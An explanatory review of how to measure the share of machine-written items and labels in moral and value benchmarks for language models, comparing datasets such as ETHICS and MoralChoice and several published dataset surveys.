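# Auditing the share of machine-written items and labels in moral and value benchmarks

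## What counts as machine-written in a value benchmark

A moral or value benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to judge how well a language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) represents human values. Each question is an *item*, usually a short scenario with two or more possible actions. Most items have a *label*, the reference answer or rating that researchers use to score the model. An item in one benchmark describes a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street, and offers a choice between slowing down and accelerating. The label marks slowing down as the better action. Other benchmarks pose dilemmas with no right answer. Their labels record which value each action serves, such as honesty or loyalty, so that researchers can tally a model's preferences.

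A high score on a value benchmark indicates closeness to human values only if humans supplied the values, and language models have written many of the scenarios and a good number of the labels. If a model matches a label that another model supplied, the two models agree, but people may not agree with either. A machine-written scenario with a human label is less troubling, though it still limits the human judgement to situations that a model produced. Any count of machine-written material depends on which items and labels are classed as machine-written. Nobody appears to have published an audit confined to moral and value benchmarks; the existing counts come from wider reviews of safety datasets and of language-model benchmarks generally.

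### Items, labels and points of entry

A *machine-written item* is an item whose text a language model generated, whether or not a person checked it afterwards. A *machine label* is a label that a language model produced. A dataset is *fully synthetic* if language models generated all of its items, and *mixed* if people and language models each produced some of the items, text or labels. A fully synthetic dataset can also be mixed, because its labels may come from people. Machine content is *disclosed* if the dataset's paper or files report it and *undisclosed* if they do not.

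Researchers can use a language model at several stages of building a benchmark. It can draft scenarios from an instruction alone or expand a small set of human-written examples. It can also write answer options, label items, score and filter candidate items, or translate finished ones. Some of these steps produce the benchmark's text, while others only affect which text is kept or what counts as a good answer.

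A benchmark that people wrote makes the best baseline. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a collection of scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday right and wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of them after passing a qualification test. Other workers then labelled each item afresh. For justice, duty and the short everyday scenarios, five people judged every item and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Comparisons of well-being went to seven people, and character traits to three, who had to be unanimous. About 11,000 longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and others vote on who was in the wrong; the vote served as the label, provided that at least 100 votes had come in and 95 percent of them pointed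 the same way. The published splits add up to 134,420 examples. (Whether crowd workers still write their own answers, now that a chatbot will do it for them, is a separate problem.)

Even in ETHICS, language models affected which items went into the Hard Test, though humans wrote and labelled all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on part of the data, measured how badly they did on the rest, and repeated this over five different splits. They then put the 18,604 examples with the worst results in the Hard Test.

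### Drafting and expanding

MoralChoice, the source of the pedestrian example, shows both ways of getting scenarios out of a model. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, based it on ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", and built it in two halves. For the low-ambiguity half, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a rule and instructions, but no examples, and asked for 25 scenarios at a time. This produced 1,142 scenarios, of which 687 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases and annotators they had hired removed ambiguous ones. In the high-ambiguity half, both actions are in some way objectionable, and the models then available wrote poor and repetitive scenarios without examples. The researchers therefore wrote 100 by hand, ten for each rule, and gave them five at a time as examples to text-davinci-003,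 an older OpenAI model. They generated 2,000 scenarios and reduced them to 680.

Scherrer and colleagues twice give the total size of MoralChoice as 1,767 items, but its two parts, of 687 and 680 items, add up to 1,367. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) reused MoralChoice in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* and report the same two parts, so the larger total is almost certainly a mistake. An auditor who copied it would overstate the number of items by 29 percent. The machine-written share is between 93 percent (1,267 of 1,367 items), if all 100 handwritten seeds are among the final 680, and 100 percent, if none are. The expanded items count as machine-written either way, because the definition depends on who produced the text, not on who had the idea.

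Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) used no human examples in *Right vs. Right*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo suggest domains in which ethical dilemmas arise, such as healthcare, sports and law enforcement. Then they named a domain and a pair of conflicting values, such as truth and loyalty, and asked for scenarios, each with two actions and the good and bad consequences of both. GPT-3.5 wrote 820 of the resulting 1,730 dilemmas, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the other 910 from the same prompts. They added Claude partly for variety and partly to reduce the bias that may arise when one model writes all the dilemmas and is also tested on them.

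*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) includes a moral-foundations set in which the answer options matter as much as the scenarios. The set draws on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that traces moral judgements to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each scenario and six courses of action, one for each concern, under rules that the researchers had drawn up with help from moral psychologists. A tested model can choose only among these options, so if GPT-4o writes dull or implausible ones for sanctity, every model will seem to give little weight to sanctity. The researchers report that it was hard to get equally compelling options for all six concerns.

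It can be unclear what counts as an item. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, built AMAeval to test whether language models could serve as moral assistants that help a person think a problem through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote 40 scenarios, with four published dilemmas as examples. For each scenario, the models derived a specific precept from each of five moral values and wrote out the reasoning, which gave 200 samples. For half of the scenarios, the models also argued that every plausible action satisfied each precept and, separately, that it violated it, which gave another 1,090. The benchmark therefore has 40 items if an item is a scenario and 1,290 if it is a piece of reasoning to be judged. The second count fits the definition better because each sample has its own label, but an audit that mixed the two conventions across datasets would produce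 meaningless totals.

### Who decides the answer

The simplest arrangement for machine-written items is to have people label them. In MoralChoice, three annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered each question, and the majority decided. They said which moral rules an action broke and, in the low-ambiguity half, whether one action was clearly better. The prompt for that half had told GPT-4 to write scenarios in which anyone with common sense would choose Action 1, so the model in effect proposed the answer and people confirmed it. All three annotators agreed on whether Action 1 was clearly better in 90 percent of cases. It still seems right to call these human labels, because the annotators were free to reject the proposed answer and Scherrer and colleagues dropped the scenarios that the majority found ambiguous. A stricter auditor could reasonably put "machine-proposed,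 human-confirmed" labels in a separate category.

The graders of AMAeval, drawn from a pool of eight people with graduate-level education or more, had the harder job of rating the derivation of a precept from 1 to 4, or marking the value as irrelevant, and judging arguments about actions correct or incorrect. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.68 for the derivations and 0.70 for the arguments, which is respectable for this sort of judgement but leaves real disagreement in the labels. These grades are the reference answers for only one part of the benchmark. In the other part, the tested model writes its own reasoning. People can't grade every new answer, so Galatolo and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the human grades to classify the answers instead. It reached 75 percent accuracy on test examples in each of its two tasks. About half of the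 final AMAeval score therefore depends on human grades and about half on this classifier.

Labels can also come straight from the prompt that generated the item, without anyone judging the result. Yuan and colleagues told the model to write one action that follows the first value and one that follows the second, then counted every choice of the first action as a choice of the first value. They kept 1,730 of 1,840 responses, removing those that did not follow the required format exactly or whose explanation did not mention both values. These rules cannot detect an action that is supposed to express loyalty and does not. They report no human check, and any errors in the labels carry over to their finding that models prefer truth to loyalty in 93 percent of cases. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), which describes a dataset of values, rights and duties that bear on particular situations, goes further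 by counting a value as relevant to a situation because the model generated it for that situation, and using values generated for other situations as the irrelevant ones.

The moral-foundations set combines labels of this kind with a machine filter. Jotautaitė and colleagues turned their writing rules into 20 questions and had GPT-4o use them to score more than 2,500 of its own dilemmas. They kept the 1,079 with the best grades and the most even spread of foundations. One of the researchers graded 10 percent of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92 percent of cases. This shows that GPT-4o applied the rules much as one of the people behind the dataset would, but about nine dilemmas in ten have no human grade. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset is both model-generated and model-annotated and may carry the biases of one model. GPT-4o was also the most consistent of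 the models they tested. It may simply be more consistent than the others, or it may have benefited from answering questions that it had written and selected, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

### Human answers in machine words

MoralChoice puts human judgements on machine text whose only human source was a rule and some examples. A dataset can also start with human judgements and have a model write text around them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Integrated Values Survey, which holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries to questions on topics such as family, work, religion and politics. It uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. For every respondent and every group of related questions, one of three language models, chosen at random, was given the person's answers and demographic profile. The model wrote a realistic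 request for advice, a response in line with the answers and a response against them. A second pass lengthened both responses to make them read like a chatbot's. PLURAL is a training dataset, not a benchmark, but a benchmark could be made the same way.

Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 such triplets. But the procedure they describe, with 2,000 respondents, 41 groups of questions and five triplets for each group, would give at most 410,000, which is another reason to recompute totals before pooling them. All the text used to train a model on this data is machine-written, but the choice of the better response is based on a person's survey answers, to the extent that the generating model preserved them. The researchers checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 49 (98 percent) were true to the survey answers. They also tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of five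 countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4 percent of the time with the raw survey answers and 78.0 percent with the generated text, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so most of the national signal survives. The rewriting may not account for the whole drop, because the classifier received the survey answers one by one but received the text as a numerical summary.

Machine translation would raise the same problem, because the content is human but the wording is a machine's. The definition used here counts a machine-translated item as machine-written. None of these datasets includes one, and the question doesn't arise for PLURAL because all of its text was generated in English.

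A benchmark can also acquire machine-written items by borrowing them from another dataset. *EigenBench* (2025) draws its scenarios mainly from questions that people posted on Reddit, but also from human volunteers' opening messages to chatbots and from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas written by a language model. An auditor who checks only whether the builders of *EigenBench* generated items themselves will miss the AIRiskDilemmas scenarios, so the auditor has to trace each borrowed part to its source.

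| Dataset | Who wrote the items | Who made the labels | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues | Crowd workers and Reddit users | Crowd workers and Reddit voters | Other crowd workers; two small language models picked the Hard Test |
| MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues | GPT-4 (687); text-davinci-003 from 100 handwritten seeds (680) | Three hired annotators per question; GPT-4 proposed the better action in the low-ambiguity half | The researchers reviewed the scenarios |
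| AMAeval, Galatolo and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (40 scenarios, 1,290 samples) | People from a pool of eight; a trained classifier for new answers | The same people, who could flag bad samples |
| Moral-foundations set, Jotautaitė and colleagues | GPT-4o (1,079) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o; an author for 10 percent |
| Right vs. Right, Yuan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo (820) and Claude 3 Sonnet (910) | The same two models, as the prompt required | Two formal rules; no human check reported |
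| PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues | Three language models, from survey answers (about 500,000) | Survey respondents, through the models | The researchers, for 50 triplets |

PLURAL is not a benchmark, so these counts cover only the other five datasets. Language models wrote the scenarios in four of them. Models made the labels in two, or three if AMAeval's classifier counts. Only Right vs. Right has machine-written items with no reported human check. If every use of a language model counts, including selecting hard examples, all five qualify. The machine-made share of the same five datasets can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent, depending on the definition. MoralChoice alone is 93 to 100 percent machine-made by its items and zero by its labels, or 50 percent by its labels if machine-proposed answers count. A single figure is of little use unless the audit specifies whether it refers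 to items or labels.

### Three kinds of share

Once the auditor has settled what counts, there remains the question of what to divide by. The *dataset share* is the fraction of datasets that contain any machine-written items or machine labels. The *item share* is the fraction of all items, pooled across datasets, that are machine-written or machine-labelled. The *share weighted by use* takes the machine-made fraction of each dataset and averages these fractions, giving more weight to the datasets that researchers use more. Suppose that dataset *i* has *n* items, of which *m* are machine-made, and that researchers have run *u* evaluations with it. Then

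$$\text{item share} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{share weighted by use} = \frac{\sum_i u_i \,(m_i/n_i)}{\sum_i u_i}.$$

Four invented datasets show how far apart the results can be.

| Dataset | Items | Machine-made items | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| C | 600 | 600 | 5 |
| D | 400 | 100 | 10 |

Three of the four datasets contain machine content, so the dataset share is 75 percent. Of the 10,000 items, 1,700 are machine-made, so the item share is 17 percent. Weighted by use, the share is (60 × 0 + 25 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 10 × 0.25) / 100, or 32.5 percent. These shares measure different things, and none is the one true figure. The dataset share describes how common the practice is among benchmark builders, but it counts dataset D, which is three-quarters human, the same as B, which is entirely machine-made. The item share is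 the chance that an item drawn at random from the pool is machine-made. The weighted share is the closest of the three to the machine-made share of the items behind published scores.

Real datasets differ in size far more than these, so including or excluding a single one can greatly change the item share. Across the five benchmarks in the earlier table, with AMAeval counted by samples and the MoralChoice seeds counted as machine-written, 5,466 of 139,886 items are machine-written. That is an item share of 4 percent, compared with a dataset share of 80 percent, because ETHICS is so large. Adding PLURAL at its stated size of 500,000 raises the item share to 79 percent but the dataset share only to 83 percent. These datasets are illustrations, not a sample, so the percentages don't estimate anything about the field.

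Anyone who weights benchmarks by use also has to choose whether to count citations, downloads, published evaluations or the number of questions put to models. The study by Shaw and colleagues is a small example of how this choice affects the result. They tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt change a model's moral judgements, using all 1,367 scenarios from MoralChoice, 500 from the crowdsourced Norm Bank and 250 posts from the Reddit forum already mentioned. Only MoralChoice, one of the three sources, is machine-written, but it supplies 65 percent of the scenarios. They also ran each MoralChoice scenario twice, once with the two actions in each order. If the other scenarios ran once under each condition, MoralChoice accounts for about 78 percent of the text prompts that each model answered.

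## What reviewers found by reading methods sections

The simplest way to learn who wrote a benchmark is to read the methods section of the paper that introduced it, which normally describes how the researchers collected or generated the items. A reviewer can sort many datasets by origin this way. Several teams have published such reviews since 2024, but most of their figures cover safety datasets or language-model benchmarks in general. One team recorded enough about each dataset to allow a rough count for value datasets alone.

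The work follows a standard order: define the population, search for candidates, screen them, write a codebook, code each paper, and check whether the coders agree. Choices at every step affect the final percentage.

### Deciding what to count

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Its population, meaning the datasets its conclusions are meant to cover, was limited to text datasets that were available for download on GitHub or Hugging Face (two sites for sharing code and data) and had appeared before December 17, 2024. It defined safety broadly, including bias, toxic language and dangerous requests as well as social, moral and ethical values.

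Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from papers instead of datasets. They sought every paper at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences that introduced a benchmark for language models, on any subject. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, is closest to the present topic. It surveys papers since 2020 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, but leaves out some that dealt narrowly with alignment or with a model's moral or cultural identity. A benchmark that measures whose opinions a model's answers match could therefore fall outside the survey, while Röttger and colleagues count such benchmarks as value datasets.

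A fourth team, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), studied why benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, and recorded the origin of the data as one possible cause. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents from large model developers, kept those that appeared in at least five of the documents, and added highly cited benchmarks from a literature search. They then added benchmarks of kinds that were scarce, such as multilingual ones. This makes sense for testing hypotheses, but the mix of the 60 benchmarks partly reflects the researchers' choices and can't be taken as representative of the field.

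### Searching and screening

Röttger and colleagues distrusted keyword searches because terms such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results and still miss relevant work that never uses the word "safety". In January 2024 they put a first list of 44 datasets on a website and asked other researchers what was missing, which added 51 more. They then followed the references in the papers behind these 95 datasets, and in each new paper they found, to reach a total of 144. This method depends on what the community knows and cites, and they say they probably missed some datasets. For instance, the value dataset described in *Value Kaleidoscope* is not on their list, though it may not have met one of their inclusion criteria.

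Bean and colleagues filtered 46,114 conference papers by keyword, keeping the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". This method is easy to repeat, but it misses any moral test whose builders call it a dataset or a survey instead of a benchmark. Snoswell and colleagues searched scholarly databases by keyword, used two AI search tools to look for more papers, and then followed citations backwards and forwards for six rounds until no new papers turned up. They ended with 69 papers.

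Screening removes the candidates that don't belong. Bean and colleagues gave the first pass to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which reduced the 2,189 papers to 522. Human reviewers rejected 77 of those and kept 445. On 50 papers that people had also judged, the model had an F1 score of 84 percent. F1 combines precision *P*, the fraction of accepted papers that are eligible, with recall *R*, the fraction of eligible papers that the model accepts:

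$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The human decisions suggest that the model's precision was at least 445/522, or 85 percent. It may have been higher, because the reviewers also applied a fourth criterion that the model had not used, whether the benchmark was really new. With an F1 of 84 percent, precision between 85 and 100 percent implies recall between 83 and 72 percent, so the model would have discarded between 17 and 28 percent of the eligible papers. The estimate is rough, since a random 50 of the 2,189 papers would include only about a dozen eligible ones. The loss would distort the machine-written share only if the discarded papers differed from the rest in how their builders obtained items, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

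### What the codebooks record

A codebook lists what reviewers must record and which answers they may choose. The codebook for *SafetyPrompts* has 23 fields, three of which cover how a dataset was created. Reviewers use one to classify the creator as human, machine or hybrid, another to classify the data as original, sampled from elsewhere or mixed, and the third to give a free description. The codebook has no field for who made the labels.

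The codebook defines the creator field only as "who or what created the data", which leaves hard cases to the coder. The results appear in *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), the public version of the review's data. The catalogue lists LatentJailbreak as hybrid, although researchers made its 416 prompts by combining handwritten templates with lists of terms, and no language model wrote any of them. It lists WorldValuesBench as human-written, although its builders also used templates to turn survey questions into prompts. SGBench is listed as human-written too, although its builders used both templates and language models to expand it. "Hybrid" therefore doesn't always mean "partly written by a language model", and datasets listed as "human-written" can include text from one.

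Bean and colleagues let coders record several sources for one benchmark, such as handcrafted items, items from an older benchmark and model-generated items. This suits the many benchmarks that people and models built together, but readers can't work out from the published shares how many items came from each source. Akhtar and colleagues hypothesized that human-authored benchmarks resist saturation better than "synthetic or hybrid ones". Their analysis compares expert-curated, crowdsourced and synthetic benchmarks, which mixes whether people wrote the items with how expert those people were.

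An auditor of value benchmarks would do better with one question about the source of the item text and another about the source of the labels, each with a count of items per source. None of the four codebooks has this.

### Agreement between coders

Two people who read the same methods section may code it differently, and the usual check is to have both code a sample independently. Bean and colleagues did this for 46 randomly chosen papers and report a mean kappa of 0.524 over 30 questions. They used the Brennan–Prediger version of kappa, which assumes that a coder who guesses picks each option equally often. If a question has *q* options and the coders agree on a fraction *p* of the papers, then

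$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}.$$

An agreement score of 0.524 is moderate at best. For a yes-or-no question, it means that two coders agree on 76 percent of papers, compared with 50 percent if they guessed.

How much this matters for the machine-written share depends on which questions coders disagreed on. Some of the 30 call for judgement, such as whether the definition of a concept is contested. Whether a language model generated the items is closer to a fact, and coders may well agree on it more often. If they do not, and each coder independently misclassifies a fraction *e* of the papers, at the same rate in both directions, then kappa for a yes-or-no question equals (1 − 2*e*)², which gives an error rate of about 14 percent. If 24 percent of benchmarks truly contained model-generated items, coders with that error rate would report 31 percent, because there are more benchmarks without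 such items to misclassify than with them. Bean and colleagues' real error is probably smaller, because after one reviewer had coded a paper, a second translated the answers into a fixed list of options and the first checked the translation.

The methods sections of the other three reviews describe sensible precautions but give no figure for agreement. *SafetyPrompts* had two authors review every candidate dataset. Akhtar and colleagues had 23 annotators, a second review of each benchmark and a final check for consistency. Snoswell and colleagues settled disagreements about which papers to include through discussion.

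### Safety datasets and the value datasets among them

Röttger and colleagues found that language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5, had generated all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released in 2023 and 2024 (20.6 percent). (The first version of their paper also covered 102 datasets, but that was its total, so the match is a coincidence.) They add that many recent datasets use a language model to expand human-written text, but they don't give a number.

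Of the 144 datasets, 23 concern value alignment, which the team defines as the ethical, moral or social behaviour of language models. The review does not divide these by whether people or machines wrote them, but the catalogue describes each one, so they can be counted. As of April 2025, Röttger classed 17 as human-written, four as hybrid and two as machine-written. All eight that appeared before 2023 are human-written, as are nine of the 15 later ones. Nobody has published this tally as a finding, but it is the nearest thing to a count for value benchmarks.

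By these codes, 13 percent of the value datasets since 2023 are fully machine-written, compared with 21 percent of safety datasets in general. The difference means little, because one more fully machine-written dataset would raise the 13 percent to 20. Machine-written and hybrid datasets together make up 40 percent of the value datasets. The codes also leave out a good deal that the catalogue's descriptions of individual datasets include.

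| Value dataset | Entries | Röttger's code | What the catalogue says about machine content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelWrittenPersona | 133,204 | Machine | An unnamed language model generated the questions |
| CValuesResponsibilityMC | 1,712 | Machine | Created automatically from human-written prompts |
| KorNAT | 10,000 | Hybrid | GPT-3.5 generated questions from keywords in media and surveys |
| MoralChoice | 1,767 | Hybrid | GPT models generated most scenarios |
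| CMoralEval | 30,388 | Hybrid | GPT-3.5 turned material from Chinese television and other media into templates |
| MultiTP | 107,000 | Hybrid | Machine translation of trolley-style dilemmas into 106 languages |
| Machiavelli | 572,322 | Human | A language model annotated the choices in human-written adventure stories |
| PRISM | 8,011 | Human | Conversations include replies from language models |
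| DICES350 and DICES990 | 1,340 | Human | Conversations include replies from a language model |

KorNAT belongs with the fully synthetic datasets because the classification depends on who produced the text. That brings the total to three of 15. If none of MoralChoice's 100 handwritten seeds remain in the final set, it is fully synthetic too, and the total is four, or 27 percent. MultiTP is also almost entirely machine-written, because 106 of its 107 language versions were machine-translated from English, although people designed the experiment its dilemmas come from.

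Machiavelli is the clearest case of a dataset that needs a separate codebook field for labels. It tests whether a model playing a text adventure behaves ethically. People wrote the stories, but a language model annotated the choices, so a codebook without that field would correctly record the text as "human" but miss the machine-made labels. With Machiavelli included, seven of the 15 datasets (47 percent) have machine-made text or labels. PRISM and the two DICES datasets would bring the total to ten (67 percent). It seems better to leave them out because they are openly designed to collect people's judgements of chatbot replies, but an auditor who applied the definition of a machine-written item literally would have to include them.

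The dataset share also depends on what counts as one dataset. The catalogue has separate entries for the two versions of DICES but a single entry for ModelWrittenPersona, which consists of 133 datasets on different traits and beliefs. As catalogued, two of 23 value datasets are machine-written. If each of the 133 had its own entry, it would be 134 of 155, or 86 percent.

The item share is even less stable. The 23 datasets have about 22.9 million entries, and the six machine-written or hybrid ones supply 284,071 of them. That is 1.2 percent, counting every entry in a hybrid dataset as machine-made. But WorldValuesBench alone has 21.5 million entries, because it turns individual respondents' answers to 239 survey questions into separate prompts. Without it, the share is 20 percent, or 62 percent if Machiavelli is included for its machine labels. The entries range from single sentences to whole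 conversations, so none of these figures deserves much weight.

Reviewers who work from papers also repeat the papers' mistakes. The catalogue lists MoralChoice as having 1,767 items, an incorrect total copied from Scherrer and colleagues, although a note directly below gives the correct sizes of the benchmark's two parts.

The boundaries of the value category are also debatable. Röttger classifies Flames, subtitled *Benchmarking Value Alignment of LLMs in Chinese*, under broad safety, and a test of gender bias in moral judgements under bias. With only 15 recent value datasets, reclassifying two or three datasets could noticeably change the result.

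The machine-written share would probably be lower if datasets were weighted by use. Röttger and colleagues found that nine popular benchmark collections draw on 26 open safety datasets, most of which appear in only one collection. Six appear in three or more, and the only value dataset among those six is ETHICS, which people wrote and labelled. The five safety datasets that developers used most often when releasing leading models all date from 2020 or 2022. Older datasets have had time to become standard, and few of them are machine-written. These usage findings cover models that led the rankings in July 2024, and habits may have changed since.

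### Benchmarks on every subject

Bean and colleagues give two percentages that are easy to confuse. In 31.2 percent of the 445 papers, or about 139, the builders generated at least some test items with a language model. In 47.5 percent, they generated synthetic examples to enlarge the benchmark.

The lower figure comes from a question about sources, where handcrafted items (43.3 percent) and items from existing benchmarks (42.6 percent) were more common than items from language models. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a benchmark could have several sources. The higher figure concerns enlargement, and Bean and colleagues don't say that a language model made the extra examples. A program that swaps names and numbers in a template also makes synthetic examples. Even if every benchmark with model-generated items was also enlarged, at least 16 percent of benchmarks must have obtained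 synthetic examples in some other way. Coders may also have counted light rewording by a model as enlargement but not as a source of items.

Both figures are shares of benchmarks, so each benchmark counts once however many of its items a model wrote. Bean and colleagues still report enough to cap the share of benchmarks that are fully machine-written. Only 33.6 percent of benchmarks relied on a single source, and the most common single source was another benchmark, at 7.7 percent. Benchmarks with a language model as their only source therefore cannot exceed 7.7 percent, so most of the 31.2 percent must also have used other sources.

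That cap is well below the 20.6 percent that Röttger and colleagues found for recent safety datasets. Safety researchers may rely more on generated prompts, which are easy to produce and often need no reference answer. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Bean and colleagues include papers from as early as 2018, though only 14 of the 2,189 candidates date from 2018 and 2019. They may also have coded a benchmark as having two sources if a model expanded it from handwritten examples.

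Only 36 of the papers (8.1 percent) deal mainly with alignment, and the results section doesn't give the sources of their items separately, so there is no good reason to assume that the overall 31.2 percent applies to them. Builders of value benchmarks might use language models more than builders of mathematics benchmarks do, because they can't take questions from school exams, or they might use them less, because they can take questions from opinion surveys.

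The paper also covers machine labels in less detail than machine-written items. It reports that 17.1 percent of benchmarks use a language model as a judge for at least part of the scoring, and 3.1 percent use one for all of it. A judge, like the classifier in AMAeval, grades the tested model's answers, whereas a label exists before anyone runs the test, so a benchmark can have machine labels or a machine judge without having both.

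The paper describes one of its source figures inconsistently, which makes the number risky to copy. The results section gives 38.2 percent as the share of benchmarks that use human exams and other existing sources. Later, the paper gives the same 38.2 percent as the share that reuse "data from previous benchmarks or human exams". The later description can't be right, because the share that reuse earlier benchmarks is already 42.6 percent.

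### Moral competence and culture

Snoswell and colleagues cover the right subject but did not set out to count machine-written items. Their closest figure is that 52 of their 69 papers (75 percent) compare the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as annotations by crowd workers or judgements by experts. They also describe an "emerging trend" of having generative models provide judgements or add to existing datasets, citing two papers, but the conference version of the survey gives no count. Machine labels can distort a comparison with a reference standard only in papers that make one, so at most 75 percent of these papers could have this problem, and the number that do is unknown.

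Snoswell and colleagues also report that 37 papers (54 percent) present models with what they call artificial dilemmas. "Artificial" here describes the situation, not who wrote it. A runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it is artificial because hardly anyone will ever have to make that choice, but philosophers devised it long before language models existed. GPT-4 wrote the MoralChoice scenario about a driver and a pedestrian, which is an ordinary situation. The other two categories are staged everyday scenarios, in 24 papers, and cases found in real-world sources, in 14. Some papers fall into more than one category. Only the real-world category gives much indication of authorship, and even there someone may have used a chatbot to help write a forum post.

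The survey points to machine-written items that an audit of released files would miss. In 66 of the 69 papers, the test cases are fixed in advance. But Snoswell and colleagues also cite three recent papers in which a generative system produces new dilemmas during the test, which they welcome because models can't have seen these dilemmas in training. Such a benchmark has no fixed number of items, so it can be counted in a share of datasets but not in a share of items.

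Unlike the other reviews, this survey counts papers that apply an existing benchmark as well as papers that introduce one, so a popular dataset can be counted several times. This difference is useful because coding the origin of the items in all 69 papers would give a result closer to a share weighted by use than to a share of datasets.

Akhtar and colleagues coded the origin of each benchmark's data, but their main text doesn't give the counts. It gives group sizes for most other properties, such as 56 public and four private benchmarks, or 14 that use templates and 46 that do not. For origin, it reports only how it relates to saturation. Fully synthetic benchmarks show little saturation so far, but they are also relatively new, so the effect of synthetic data is hard to separate from the effect of age. Expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Even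 a full count would describe the benchmarks that large developers like to report, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or programming rather than morals or values.

Many cultural benchmarks concern norms and values. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main datasets one at a time but does not classify them by whether people or machines wrote the items. Its descriptions include both extremes. A system looked up facts and automatically turned them into CultureSynth-7's questions and answers in seven languages, while people wrote all 1,696 questions of CulturalBench, which covers 45 regions. Branco and colleagues are more concerned with the content of the questions. They object that many datasets test encyclopedic knowledge or tourist stereotypes, and they reject surveys of values as a way of measuring cultural alignment.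 An audit of value benchmarks could reuse little of their selection of datasets.

Earlier surveys of morality in language processing also had different aims. Snoswell and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which Vida, Simon and Lauscher examined 92 papers and found that many did not define their moral terms. Nobody seems to have audited machine authorship in cultural benchmarks either, so the 15 recent value datasets in the catalogue are the best direct evidence from reading papers.

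### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The mean of 20.6 and 31.2 percent is about 26 percent, but it would not describe any real group of benchmarks.

| Review | What counts as one | Latest work included | Result on machine content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | An open safety dataset | December 2024 | 20.6 percent of those since 2023 fully generated by language models |
| Röttger's catalogue, value datasets only | An open value dataset | December 2024 | 13 percent of those since 2023 machine-written and 27 percent hybrid |
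| Bean and colleagues | A conference paper that introduces a benchmark | 2024 | 31.2 percent with some model-generated items; 47.5 percent with some synthetic examples |
| Snoswell and colleagues | A paper that evaluates moral competence | July 2025 | No count; 75 percent compare models with a reference |
| Akhtar and colleagues | A widely used text benchmark | Developers' reports up to November 2025 | No count in the main text |

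The main obstacle to comparing the reviews is that 20.6 percent refers to full use of language models and 31.2 percent to any use. Among the value datasets, the share triples from 13 percent for full use to 40 percent for any use. The comparable figures are therefore 40 percent and Bean and colleagues' 31.2 percent for any use, and 13 percent and their ceiling of 7.7 percent for full use. The value datasets come out higher in both comparisons, but they are so few, and the populations so different, that this is only a hint.

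The reviews also cover some of the same datasets. Snoswell and colleagues cite ETHICS and MoralChoice, which are also among the 144 safety datasets. Anyone pooling the reviews would need to match the lists by name first to avoid counting such datasets twice.

Both reviews with usable percentages stop at the end of 2024, almost two years ago. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the number of papers on moral competence doubles about every 14 months. If that rate has held since their search ended in July 2025, more than half of existing papers are newer than their survey. Language models also write much better scenarios than they did when GPT-3.5 was the usual choice, so the share of machine-written benchmarks has probably risen, but the old figures can't show by how much. In the catalogue, three of eight value datasets from 2023 and three of seven from 2024 were machine-written or hybrid,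 so there is no clear trend there either.

### What the papers leave out

Every figure so far depends on what dataset builders chose to report. If a paper doesn't mention a language model, a coder will usually class the dataset as human-written, whether the builders avoided language models or simply didn't think them worth mentioning. Röttger's entry for MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 questions about when people may break a rule, marks this doubt with a question mark: "written by the authors (?)". That dataset dates from 2022, when few researchers could have had a chatbot write their questions. A 2024 paper that didn't mention language models would be much harder to interpret, and how an auditor classifies such papers can change the result by many percentage points.

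Builders can also be wrong about who wrote their data. When they report that crowd workers wrote the items, the coder records human authorship, but the workers may have pasted in chatbot output without the builders knowing. Reading the paper more closely can't reveal this.

Borrowed items are becoming more common, and a coder has to trace them to their source. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023. The source paper may also be vague about who or what wrote the items.

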